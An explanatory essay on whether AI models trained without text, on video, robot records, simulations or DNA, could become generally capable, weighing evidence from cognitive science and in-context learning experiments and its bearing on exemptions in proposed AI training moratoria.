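# Can AI trained on video, robot and simulation data, without text, become generally capable?

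## What would it mean for a model trained without text to be general?

The best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that got most of their ability from predicting text. Among other large models, video generators learn from footage, robot models from recordings of robots moving and handling objects, and game-playing agents from simulated worlds. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on such data, without text, could handle as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

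The disagreement matters for proposals to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. Several groups have made such proposals, which usually exempt narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays or steers a car. If a halt came into force and a company then announced a very large model trained only on video, or only on robot data, whoever enforced the halt would have to decide whether to exempt the model as narrow AI.

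A training moratorium is a ban on training new AI models beyond some limit, for a set period or until regulators judge it safe to continue. The limit is normally an amount of computing, since inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure intelligence. A carve-out exempts a named kind of training from the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes carve-outs for safe systems with a single application, such as self-driving cars. A carve-out for models trained without text would be defined by training data rather than purpose, so an inspector could in principle check it without guessing at the finished model's abilities. Its safety would depend on whether a model can become general without text.

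### How a large model learns

A model's training corpus is all the data it learns from, whether its developers collected the data beforehand or the model generated it by acting in an environment. Software splits the corpus into tokens, the small units that a model reads and predicts. A text token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A video token is usually a small patch, often spanning a few frames. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into squares 16 pixels a side, yields 256 tokens. Ten seconds of video at 16 frames a second, with each frame cut the same way, would yield about 41,000 tokens, though in practice developers compress the video first to reduce the number.

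Most of the learning happens in self-supervised pretraining. Developers hide part of the data, or hold back what comes next, and the model has to predict the missing part. Nobody needs to label anything, because the data already contain the answer. For text, the usual measure of error is

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

averaged over the corpus, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. After each batch of examples an algorithm nudges the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that learning to expect "morning" after "Good" takes little more than counting which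 words follow which. A large model on a large corpus soon exhausts such easy gains. To cut its error further, they argue, it has to pick up something of the world that the text describes.

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Some large models can also adapt without changing their weights, using a few examples in their input or experience held in memory. Researchers call this in-context learning. When a model succeeds at a task without specific training or examples, they call its performance zero-shot.

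Developers count the computing behind all this in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single step of arithmetic. For the transformer, the network design behind most large models, a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban outright any training above that amount. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips at full speed would perform that much computation in under two weeks. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from early 2025, used roughly four times as much.

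That formula does not depend on what the tokens represent. Training on a trillion tokens of video takes as much compute as training on a trillion tokens of text, so a ban based only on FLOP would stop a big video model along with the language models unless it included an exception.

### Three kinds of data without words

Non-linguistic data are data whose content includes no human language. A cooking video qualifies only if the narration is removed and no captions or labels appear in the picture.

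One training example of **video** might be a ten-second clip of a hand pouring milk into a glass. The model receives the first half and predicts the second, or receives the clip with patches blanked out and fills them in. Many video generators learn by denoising instead, predicting what to remove from a clip after software has added random noise to it. The principle is close to next-word prediction, and *Position* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) draws the parallel explicitly. To get the milk right, a model has to capture something about gravity, liquids and glass. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, writing in *Visual General Intelligence*, a collection of views by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), thinks this difficulty makes the exercise worthwhile. Geirhos observes that a program trained only to name what is in a picture can get "cow" from the grass in the background, while a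 generator also has to produce the cow and its shadow.

A **sensorimotor record** is a log of a body in action. For example, a person might steer a robot arm by remote control to fold a towel. Many times a second, the log stores the camera images, the angle of each joint, the force at the gripper and the command sent to the motors. The model gets everything up to one moment and predicts the next command, and training penalises the gap between the predicted and actual commands. Some models also predict the next sensor readings. Cameras can matter less than an outsider would expect. Deva Ramanan, another contributor to the collection by Kataoka and colleagues, notes that most legged robots in demonstrations walk, and even do backflips, without vision, relying on feedback about the state of their own bodies. Some data falls between video and sensorimotor records. Researchers at Meta and New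 York University, for instance, included video paired with numerical navigation actions in one training mix, as the news site The Decoder reported.

With **simulated experience**, nobody has to collect anything. The agent, a model that chooses actions, generates its own corpus by playing, and a program can vary the layout, objects and goals of the world almost without limit. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI, gives an idea of what a single step looks like. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a set of legal actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It picks an action and gets a new grid. A training environment would usually also pay out a reward, perhaps a point for reaching an exit, and the agent would learn to maximise the expected total

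E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

### Breadth, adaptation and reach

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the many definitions of general intelligence into families and finds no family satisfactory by itself. For judging a model trained without text, general capability is best split into breadth (how many kinds of task the model can do), adaptation (how quickly it learns new ones) and reach (whether it can do abstract work such as mathematics, programming and research).

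Breadth is the most common measure of generality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and it lists video generators and robotics systems alongside language models. Under that definition a big video model would not be narrow, which would settle the exemption question. But breadth is also the easiest of the three measures to overrate, because a large enough bundle of narrow skills will look like generality. Meta's Segment Anything model, from 2023, can outline almost any object in almost any picture, from a cell under a microscope to a ship seen from the air. Its breadth is more in the subjects it handles than in the tasks it performs, and it cannot learn a game or do a sum.

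Other researchers emphasize adaptation. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also uses speed of adaptation as the measure. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world of coloured shapes, adapted quickly within that world. It could often work out what to do in an unfamiliar game within a few attempts, with its weights frozen, but it had almost no skills outside the simulation.

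A model's reach can extend to abstract skills without any training on text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, with no human games, and soon played better than any person. But DeepMind had to train a new network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Chess is also only a small part of abstract work, and it is unusually convenient for training because a computer can check who has won.

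Reach probably matters most to anyone drafting a moratorium. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before AI can automate AI research, which depends on mathematics and programming. A household robot with great breadth and quick adaptation could do harm in other ways without bringing that automation any closer.

All three come in degrees. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" and prefer five levels, the highest being an agent that can do everything human minds can do. An exemption for narrow AI needs a cut-off somewhere on that scale, and the word "narrow" does not specify one.

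A definition of general intelligence could also settle the question in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Much of what such an adult knows came from books, so a model trained without text would fail however clever it was. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues set a more accommodating standard in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They divide intelligence into ten faculties, including learning, memory and reasoning, and judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They treat text mainly as one possible output, alongside speech and movement. Lupyan and colleagues would likewise compare models on non-linguistic versions of each task. Such versions are easy to create for puzzles but harder for mathematics and programming, where the work consists of symbols. A fair test in those fields might have to teach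 the trained model some formal notation and then measure how fast it progresses.

### Necessary, cheapest, or only first

People who say that general AI needs language may mean that only training on language data can produce general capability, which is the language-necessity claim. They may instead mean that other routes would also work but would take more resources than language, the most efficient route known. Or they may mean only that developers tried language first.

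Much of the evidence fits all three. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, acquired in-context learning from web text without images, sound or a body, as Kataoka and colleagues note. That shows text can take a model far, but not whether other data could do the same. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 have the same limitation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed to avoid language and outside knowledge. At launch in March, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51%, where 100% means human efficiency. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a related competition. The agent was built around an open language model and kept notes on each game's rules.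 These results show that models trained mainly on text can now adapt to wordless games, but not that a model trained without text would fail at them.

The claim that language merely came first rests on the greater effort that has gone into it. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that text and video "have not been equally leveraged", although both are abundant online. Quartz describes world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, as "a side bet" compared with spending on language models. A narrowing gap in capability as money and computing shifted towards video and simulation would support the claim, while a gap that persisted under comparable spending would weaken it. The difference in spending so far is weak evidence by itself, since investors may have held back because the early results were worse.

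Testing whether language is the most compute-efficient route means comparing how much compute different models need to reach the same performance. Suppose that a video model needed a hundred times the FLOP of a language model to reach the same score on new games. Language would then save compute but would not be necessary. This matters for a moratorium, because a ban on text training would leave the compute-intensive route as the only legal one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If video methods improved at that pace under an exemption, they would need no more compute in a little over four years than the language model needs today. They may well not improve that fast, but the drafters of an exemption would be relying on slower progress.

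A single model trained without any language would refute the claim that language is necessary for generality if it did well on breadth, adaptation and reach. Evidence for the claim can only accumulate through failures, and these must be failures of large models, because small language models were unimpressive too. Models trained without any language are hard to find. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports that Google's video generator Veo 3 can trace edges and remove objects from a scene in a physically sensible order without training for either task. These abilities show real breadth, but *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) describes the training data of current video models as "contaminated with language", so their successes cannot refute the claim.

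Lupyan and colleagues predict that non-linguistic training will be enough, and often better than language, for the kinds of intelligence found in other animals. They expect it to fall short on reasoning by analogy, understanding other minds and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. A model trained without text that kept improving only at perception and movement would support their prediction, while one that began to reason by analogy would be strong evidence against it.

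## Why might only language produce general capability?

The fullest recent case that general capability requires language comes from psychologist Gary Lupyan, philosopher Hunter Gentry and cognitive scientist Martin Zettersten. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and a psychology journal published it the following January. They write that language "may hold the key" to more general AI systems, which is a weaker claim than saying that language is required.

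They point out that nothing in a transformer is specific to language. Researchers have used the same design to classify images and to simulate the development of chicks, and it lacks the built-in grammar that many linguists thought a language learner must have. If the network is not special, perhaps the data are. The argument has three main premises:

1. Words are compact abstractions. A word such as "debt" or "nine" picks out one feature of a situation and drops the rest, which makes that feature easy to store and reason about.
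2. These abstractions are the accumulated output of many minds. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but people readily learn them, and every language contains thousands of such ready-made concepts.
3. Predicting varied text forces a learner to recover the structure behind it. People write about their feelings, their recipes and their scientific findings, and a model cannot predict all of that well without learning how people see the world.

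Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a powerful enough learner, exposed to enough language, acquires a compressed model of the world that includes many of the concepts people think with. To show that language is strictly necessary, they would also have to show that no learner could get those concepts from anything else. They do not try to prove this, and predict only that non-linguistic systems "would struggle". They say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained on other data. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* makes such a comparison between a language model and a video model.

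### Learning to count

Their clearest example is exact number. People without number words still have two senses of quantity, both shared with other animals (Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow, 2013). One tracks up to three objects exactly. The other roughly estimates larger quantities, well enough to tell ten goats from twenty but not ten from eleven.

People seem to need a counting system to represent a number like eleven exactly. In Nicaragua, researchers tested four deaf adults known as homesigners, who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with gestures they had invented. They struggled with numbers above three, even though the people around them could count, according to TIME's *Study: Why Language Has More to Do with Math than You Think*.

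Homesigners differ from their neighbours in many ways besides vocabulary, so a comparison within one population is more informative. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, some adults can count much further than others. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi showed 30 Tsimane' adults sets of objects and asked them to produce sets of the same size. *Exact number concepts depend on language* describes the result: people matched the sets exactly as far as they could count in words, and only roughly beyond that. Those who count further may also have had more practice with exact quantities, so the words may not be the whole cause.

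The example also helps explain why text might teach a machine to count when video does not. Suppose a language model has to finish the sentence "She had nine eggs and broke two, which left". A model with only a rough sense of number might divide its probability equally among six, seven and eight, for a penalty of −log(1/3), or about 1.1. A model that can subtract would put nearly all its probability on "seven", and its penalty would be close to zero. Now suppose a video model sees two eggs roll out of a carton of nine. If it draws eight eggs in the next frame instead of seven, it gets a few hundred pixels wrong out of tens of thousands, and that error is easily lost among errors in light and shadow.

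But counting may only need symbols, not language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, accept that people can compress a picture of nine objects into the word "nine", but reply that the numeral "9" would do as well. (Two of the three also worked on the Tsimane' study. The positions are compatible, because someone might need a list of counting words to learn exact numbers but not need it afterwards.) A simulated world could also supply the incentive to count exactly. If a gate in a game opened only for exactly nine stones, a rough estimate would hurt the player as much as it hurts a model reading about eggs. But a vocabulary contains thousands of concepts, and somebody would have to build a similar task for each.

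The problem is harder for the abilities that Lupyan and colleagues expect non-linguistic systems to lack. One is theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and wishes. In a novel, we might read that a woman opened a drawer because she thought her keys were still there, while a silent film would show only her opening it. Lupyan and colleagues argue that people, too, mostly learn what others are thinking by being told. Another such ability is analogy, which often depends on attending to a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. A word like "red" singles out that feature. They also expect such systems to lack skills unrelated to survival. Most of these are cultural inventions, such as algebra, which nothing in a forest or a kitchen would lead a learner to discover.

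### Why video has lagged behind text

Video is plentiful, so a lack of data does not explain why predicting it has not produced the equivalent of a language model. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the robot company Physical Intelligence, proposed an explanation in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). He suggests that language models copy some of our mental representations from text, which records what human minds have produced, without having to discover how people came by them. He describes training on text as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If language models succeeded because predicting the next word resembles the way people learn about the world, the same method ought to work on video, and so far it has not worked nearly as well.

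Levine gave a related reason in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. To predict everything a camera pointed at a street will record, a model could study how crowds behave, or how water and ice move inside clouds, and a person could spend decades on the clouds alone. A model trained on text doesn't have to choose what to study in this way, because the people who wrote the text had already picked out what mattered to them.

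The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) estimates in *Language and Thought* that the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while fifteen seconds of low-quality video showing the theft would take about 12 million. The video holds far more information, such as what the thief looked like and how the lock broke, but most of it is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether the bicycle is gone. As a rough illustration, if training penalised errors in every bit equally, the fact of the theft would account for about one part in 60,000 of the score.

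File size is only a loose guide to how hard something is to predict, as Rothschild notes in a footnote. The difficulty depends on how uncertain the next item is, given everything before it. A blank wall, for example, fills many pixels but is easy to predict. The serious problem is detail that is both unpredictable and unimportant, like leaves moving in the wind, because a model can use much of its capacity on it and learn little of value.

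Some researchers see the same property of text as a defect. A Meta and New York University team, whose work The Decoder covered, also invoked Plato's cave, but described text as a lossy compression of reality. In their version, language models learn about the shadows and never see the objects that cast them. The team also warned that good text is running out. Both views of text can be right, depending on the task. A sentence about lifting a cup leaves out how hard to grip it, which doesn't matter to a historian but is a serious omission when training a robot.

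Levine thinks robots have a way round the problem, because a robot can use its task to decide what to look at. He compares this to watching recordings of sport for a year, which would teach you far more if you knew from the start that you would have to play tennis than if you found out only afterwards. If he is right, video might become much more useful to a model that also acts. But a goal such as folding laundry focuses attention on laundry, and it is not obvious what goal would focus it on mathematics.

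His copying hypothesis is plausible but hard to separate from more ordinary explanations, such as the larger sums that companies have spent on text. It also needs qualification, because much video is also a record of human thought. A film of a carpenter at work captures a skill that people took centuries to develop. But at least with the sound off, it usually doesn't show why the carpenter chose that joint, or what would have happened with a different wood.

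### Rothschild's version

Rothschild makes a more general argument, based on what developers have achieved so far. He argues that the only AI systems with "domain-general reasoning" are those trained extensively on language. By this term he means the ability to draw sensible conclusions about many kinds of subject (causes, places, numbers, what other people want) and to combine them in one inference. In a modest example from August 2024, he asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off. The answer assumed that the roll was lying on its side, but it combined facts about tables, paper rolls and gravity.

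He argues that general reasoning needs a representation that is both compact and universal, and that language is both. Chess notation is extremely compact but cannot describe a burglary. A large neural network can represent almost anything, but that does not help if finding the right abstractions takes more data and computing than anyone has. Language supplies many of these abstractions in advance. In his words, it "makes general inference computationally tractable", meaning that a computer can do it with a feasible amount of work.

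That is a claim about efficiency, and Rothschild says explicitly that language is not necessary for higher cognitive abilities. He makes a stronger, testable claim about current AI. He would consider it refuted by a video model trained without any language that continued videos in ways requiring good reasoning about causes, numbers and other minds. A game-playing system that learned new video games and board games as fast as people do would also refute it, in his view.

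Neither has clearly happened. Veo 3 and similar models generate impressive video, but they don't count because their training included language. DeepMind's AdA learned unfamiliar games within a few attempts. This is close to what Rothschild had in mind, but all the games took place in one simulated world. When he lightly revised the chapter in May 2026, he wrote that world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 would deserve discussion but would probably not change the basic argument.

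The argument is weakest where it infers that general capability without text is intractable because nobody has achieved it. Rothschild anticipates the objection that other approaches have simply been neglected, and replies that video games have been a major area of commercial AI research for years, so neglect cannot fully explain the lack of success. Levine similarly notes that the idea of getting intelligence by predicting video is older than the idea of getting it by predicting text. But an old idea may never have had a large budget, and language models were also unimpressive until developers made them very large.

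### Working things out in writing

Language models also use text while they are solving a problem. Many of them do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two to get 408. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so it can finish a calculation that is too long for one pass through the network. If q is the question, s a written chain of steps and a the answer, the probability of giving that answer is

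p(a | q) = Σ p(s | q) × p(a | q, s)

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. Writing helps when the model is likely to produce a good chain and the answer is easy once the chain is there.

Lupyan and colleagues compare a language model's written reasoning steps to inner speech. They think it significant that these steps improve performance on many tasks, though not all, without any extra non-linguistic training. Rothschild thinks reasoning models, which developers train to write such steps, strengthen his case. He also quotes Darwin, who held that a long train of thought needs words just as a long calculation needs figures or algebra.

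Darwin's comparison also suggests that intermediate steps could be recorded in something other than words, such as figures or algebra. AlphaZero does a kind of intermediate reasoning without language, using a search program to work through possible continuations of a game. But the search depends on a fixed set of legal moves and a clear winner, and a research project has neither. Words can record a step towards almost any goal. Language models also had many worked examples of reasoning to imitate, in textbooks, proofs and answers on internet forums. A model trained on silent video would need another medium for its intermediate steps and would have to learn to use it from far fewer examples.

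### People and animals with little or no language

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that people can think without language. If so, a machine might learn to do the same. Their evidence comes partly from brain scans. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during reading or listening with activity during a similar task without meaning, such as reading lists of made-up words. They then observe the same areas while the person does arithmetic, solves logic problems, reads computer code or thinks about someone else's beliefs. The language areas show little activity during these tasks, which engage other brain networks instead.

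People with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, provide a stronger test. Some with severe aphasia can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do algebra, reason about cause and effect, find their way around and work out what another person believes. Conversely, some people with genetic disorders such as Williams syndrome have close to typical language despite intellectual disability.

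Lupyan and colleagues cite other studies, in which people with aphasia did worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning and had trouble sorting objects by a single feature. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute such results to the language areas being close to areas used for reasoning, so that one stroke can damage both. That explanation seems fair for many patients. Even a few people who reason well with almost no language show that an adult brain can reason that way.

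The more important reply from Lupyan and colleagues is that language and other kinds of thinking can use separate brain areas without being causally independent. They argue that as people become expert in a language, the brain handles its sounds and grammar in increasingly specialised areas, but other kinds of thinking may still rely on concepts that came from language. They compare this to language models, which develop specialised circuits for matching verbs to nouns. Such a model may use quite different circuits to diagnose a patient, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of its medical knowledge came from language.

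The adults in the brain-scan and aphasia studies had spent decades learning from language before anyone tested them, so the studies show only that a mind can work without language after learning from it. The language-necessity claim is that a mind needs to learn from language to become generally capable. For AI, the studies therefore largely fail as evidence against the claim. Relevant evidence has to come from people and animals who grew up without language.

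Deaf children whose hearing parents know no sign language sometimes grow up without an established language and communicate through their own gestures, called homesign. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four Nicaraguan homesigners, aged 26 to 35. In the simplest task, the experimenter held up a card with a cat on one side and a cap on the other and asked the participant what each of them could see. The homesigners made no mistakes. They also did as well as the comparison groups at judging how an object looks from another angle and at remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. But they failed tests of false belief, which require understanding that another person thinks something untrue.

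The homesigners resembled a video model in that they had watched people all their lives without ever hearing an explanation. They also had bodies, families and normal social lives, but that was still not enough. Lack of schooling does not fully explain the result, since hearing Spanish speakers with equally little schooling did better, though not all of them passed. The study included only four homesigners, so the finding is suggestive at most, but it is what Lupyan and colleagues would predict.

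Other deficits are harder to interpret. *Language experience matters for the emergence of early numerical concepts* (Santos, Brownell and colleagues, 2023) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing preschoolers with limited early access to language were worse than hearing children at telling quantities apart. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* found harm even for quantities from one to three, which people and animals are thought to handle without words. Children with limited access to language miss a lot of information and conversation as well as vocabulary, and any of these might explain the gap.

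Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that being deprived of language in childhood causes harm, but emphasise that people who experience it can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Brain scans show that young children already have separate areas for language and reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that children start out thinking in words and later stop needing to.

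Crows, elephants, octopuses and apes solve unfamiliar problems without words, and bees can learn to tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones and apply the distinction to new shapes, according to Antikythera's *Generality*. By the standards used here, animals have considerable breadth and some capacity to adapt, but very little reach. They also start life with brains that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to reproduce the result from scratch.

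Fedorenko and colleagues agree with the other side that our species probably could not have succeeded without the knowledge that language let each generation pass to the next. This role of language matters most for training a model. Even if no human thought takes place in words, people have stored most of their mathematics, programming and science in text.

### A saving rather than a requirement

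Strict necessity is the hardest of the three claims to defend, because creatures without language had to create it. This happened again around 1980, when deaf children who had no sign language to learn from came together at a school in Managua, Nicaragua, and created one, as Gagne and Coppola recount. Those children had human brains, which may have evolved to pick up language, so a group of game-playing agents might not do the same. But the example shows that learners can produce some of these abstractions without finding them in their training data.

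Money and attention probably account for part of the gap between text and video, though none of these arguments shows how much. There are also good reasons to expect models to learn more from text per unit of computing, and these would hold even if spending had been equal, so the fact that language came first doesn't fully explain the gap.

The arguments best support the claim that language is the most efficient route known. Levine describes a shortcut and Rothschild describes a way to make a problem tractable. Both descriptions imply that a longer route may exist, though how much longer is very uncertain. With the simple tokens described earlier, fifteen seconds of video comes to about 61,000 tokens, while the sentence about the stolen bicycle comes to about six. By the rule that training compute grows with the number of tokens, training on the video would take some 10,000 times as much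 compute. Compression would narrow that gap, and a model would learn things about locks and bicycles from the video that it would not learn from the sentence. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's Sora team conceded that video contains less intelligence per bit than text but argued that there is vastly more of it.

Text probably saves a model the least work in perception and movement, where it leaves out much of what the model needs to learn, and the most in mathematics, programming and research. In those last three fields, a model without text would have to rediscover concepts that people developed over centuries, or learn them from data that contained them in another form.

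## What makes a corpus broad enough, and could sensory data qualify?

Text contains many ready-made concepts and many small problems, and some researchers think the problems matter more. One web page lists capital cities, another converts recipes from cups to grams, and a third describes an invented card game and shows a few sample hands. A model can memorise the capitals, but the card game may appear nowhere else, so the model has to work out its rules from the sample hands. If a corpus contains enough pages like that, learning a general method for picking up rules will reduce the model's error more than further memorising would. On this view, generality comes from the variety and structure of the data, so a corpus without words could also produce it.

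### From memorising to learning

The idea owes much to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), which produced in-context learning using pictures. The researchers took 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets and gave each a number as its label. In each training sequence, a network was given eight pictures with their labels, then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels. But in many sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could also get the label from those earlier examples.

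To see which method a network had learned, the researchers tested it on characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right half the time. Networks did well only if their training data contained many different characters, each of them rare, and was bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence and then not for a long while. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and slowed memorisation. This makes sense because a rare character appears too seldom to memorise, but when it does appear, its label is usually given elsewhere in the same sequence.

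Most networks in these experiments became good at either looking back or remembering. They managed both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, following

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

with α close to 1, which is roughly the pattern of words in natural languages. The design of the network mattered too. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the new characters.

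None of these properties is unique to language, and Chan and colleagues mention first-person experience as another source of them. A suitcase, for example, may be in view for an hour and then not again for months. They also suspect that developers often remove the useful pattern by accident, by making everything equally common in image collections and game environments. Unlike silent video, their own data conveniently included a label after every picture.

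In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how much variety a network needs in its training tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples, each pairing another list x with a result y = w·x plus noise, and had to predict the next result. The researchers varied M, the number of different tasks in training.

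A network can do this in two ways. It can store all M hidden lists and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of list i on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can ignore the training tasks and solve each problem afresh with a standard formula called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

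where X holds the examples, y their results, and I is the identity matrix. Storing the lists gives the lowest possible error in training, so training actually favours it, but it works badly on new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved as if it had stored them all. With more, it moved towards the general formula. Extra examples of the same tasks made the network worse at new tasks until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, after which extra examples made it better. A larger corpus is therefore no substitute for a more varied one, so hours of video alone are not a good measure of whether a corpus is broad enough.

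Doubling the length of the hidden lists only about doubled the threshold, even though the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with length, so a network can generalise after training on a tiny fraction of them. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room for memorising. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two reasons why variety favours the general method. As variety grows, memorising takes longer while learning the general method takes about as long as before, and with enough variety the network can't store all the tasks.

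But every new task in the regression experiment was another linear regression. A network that could solve all of them still couldn't sort a list. Variety seems to produce generality over the range it covers, so how general a video model becomes should depend mainly on the range of problems it has to solve to predict video.

### Learning from DNA alone

If text isn't necessary, in-context learning should also appear in large models trained on other data. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Evo2, a family of models that predict the next letter of DNA. The largest model was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter, using about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is more than twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a moratorium, and about 70% of the 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Qwen3-14B, the language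 model used for comparison.

The researchers wrote 100 rules for turning one eight-bit string into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. For each trial, they randomly picked two of the four DNA letters to stand for 0 and 1, and a third to separate the examples. If A is 0 and C is 1, an example of reversal is CACCACAC followed by CACACCAC. After a series of these pairs, they gave the model a new string, and it had to write the string that the same rule would produce. They gave Qwen3 the same problems with randomly chosen digits in place of the letters.

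With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models gave the right answer more than 40% of the time, and Qwen3-14B nearly 35%. In both families, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Always guessing the most common answer among the examples did worse, and didn't improve with more examples.

The test format suited Evo2, whose training data are all long strings of a few repeated symbols, so its lead isn't good evidence that DNA is better training data than text. In this format Qwen3 often failed even to copy a string, which it does easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks. There were also only eight trials per rule at each setting, so Evo2's 62.5% on copying means five out of eight.

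The result is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that in-context learning does not require language, because Evo2 learned from essentially no human language and can infer an unfamiliar rule from examples. But the ability is modest. Accuracy was only about 20% when all eight bits of the input affected the answer, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Evo2 has breadth or reach. DNA is also a sequence of discrete symbols, like text and unlike camera images.

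In a follow-up, *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the test to images and other data. They gave the same 100 rules to six kinds of model, with 128 trials per rule. As a control, they also shuffled the answers among the examples. Shuffling will lower the performance of a model that has been inferring the rule, but not of one that has only learned what answers tend to look like.

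| Training data | Correct with true examples | Correct with shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Integer sequences | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| DNA | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Time series | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Text | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |

ImageGPT, the image model, learned by predicting pixels, so it is the closest of these to a model of sensory data. The test presented the bits to it as coloured dots. The percentages don't rank the types of data, since some formats suit some models better. A music model gained only about one percentage point from true examples, and a chess model gained nothing. Both were small, with about 50 million weights each, and a different way of posing the problems might have worked better. Breslow and colleagues concede that nobody can yet predict which kinds of data will produce in-context learning, or at what scale.

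Video models can learn from examples too. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 to recolour pictures using an odd rule that swapped and shifted the colour channels. Given only a written description of the rule, the model did about as badly as if it had left the pictures unchanged. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts. But the model takes written instructions, so it has learned from language, and the paper does not show whether a model trained only on video would have the same ability.

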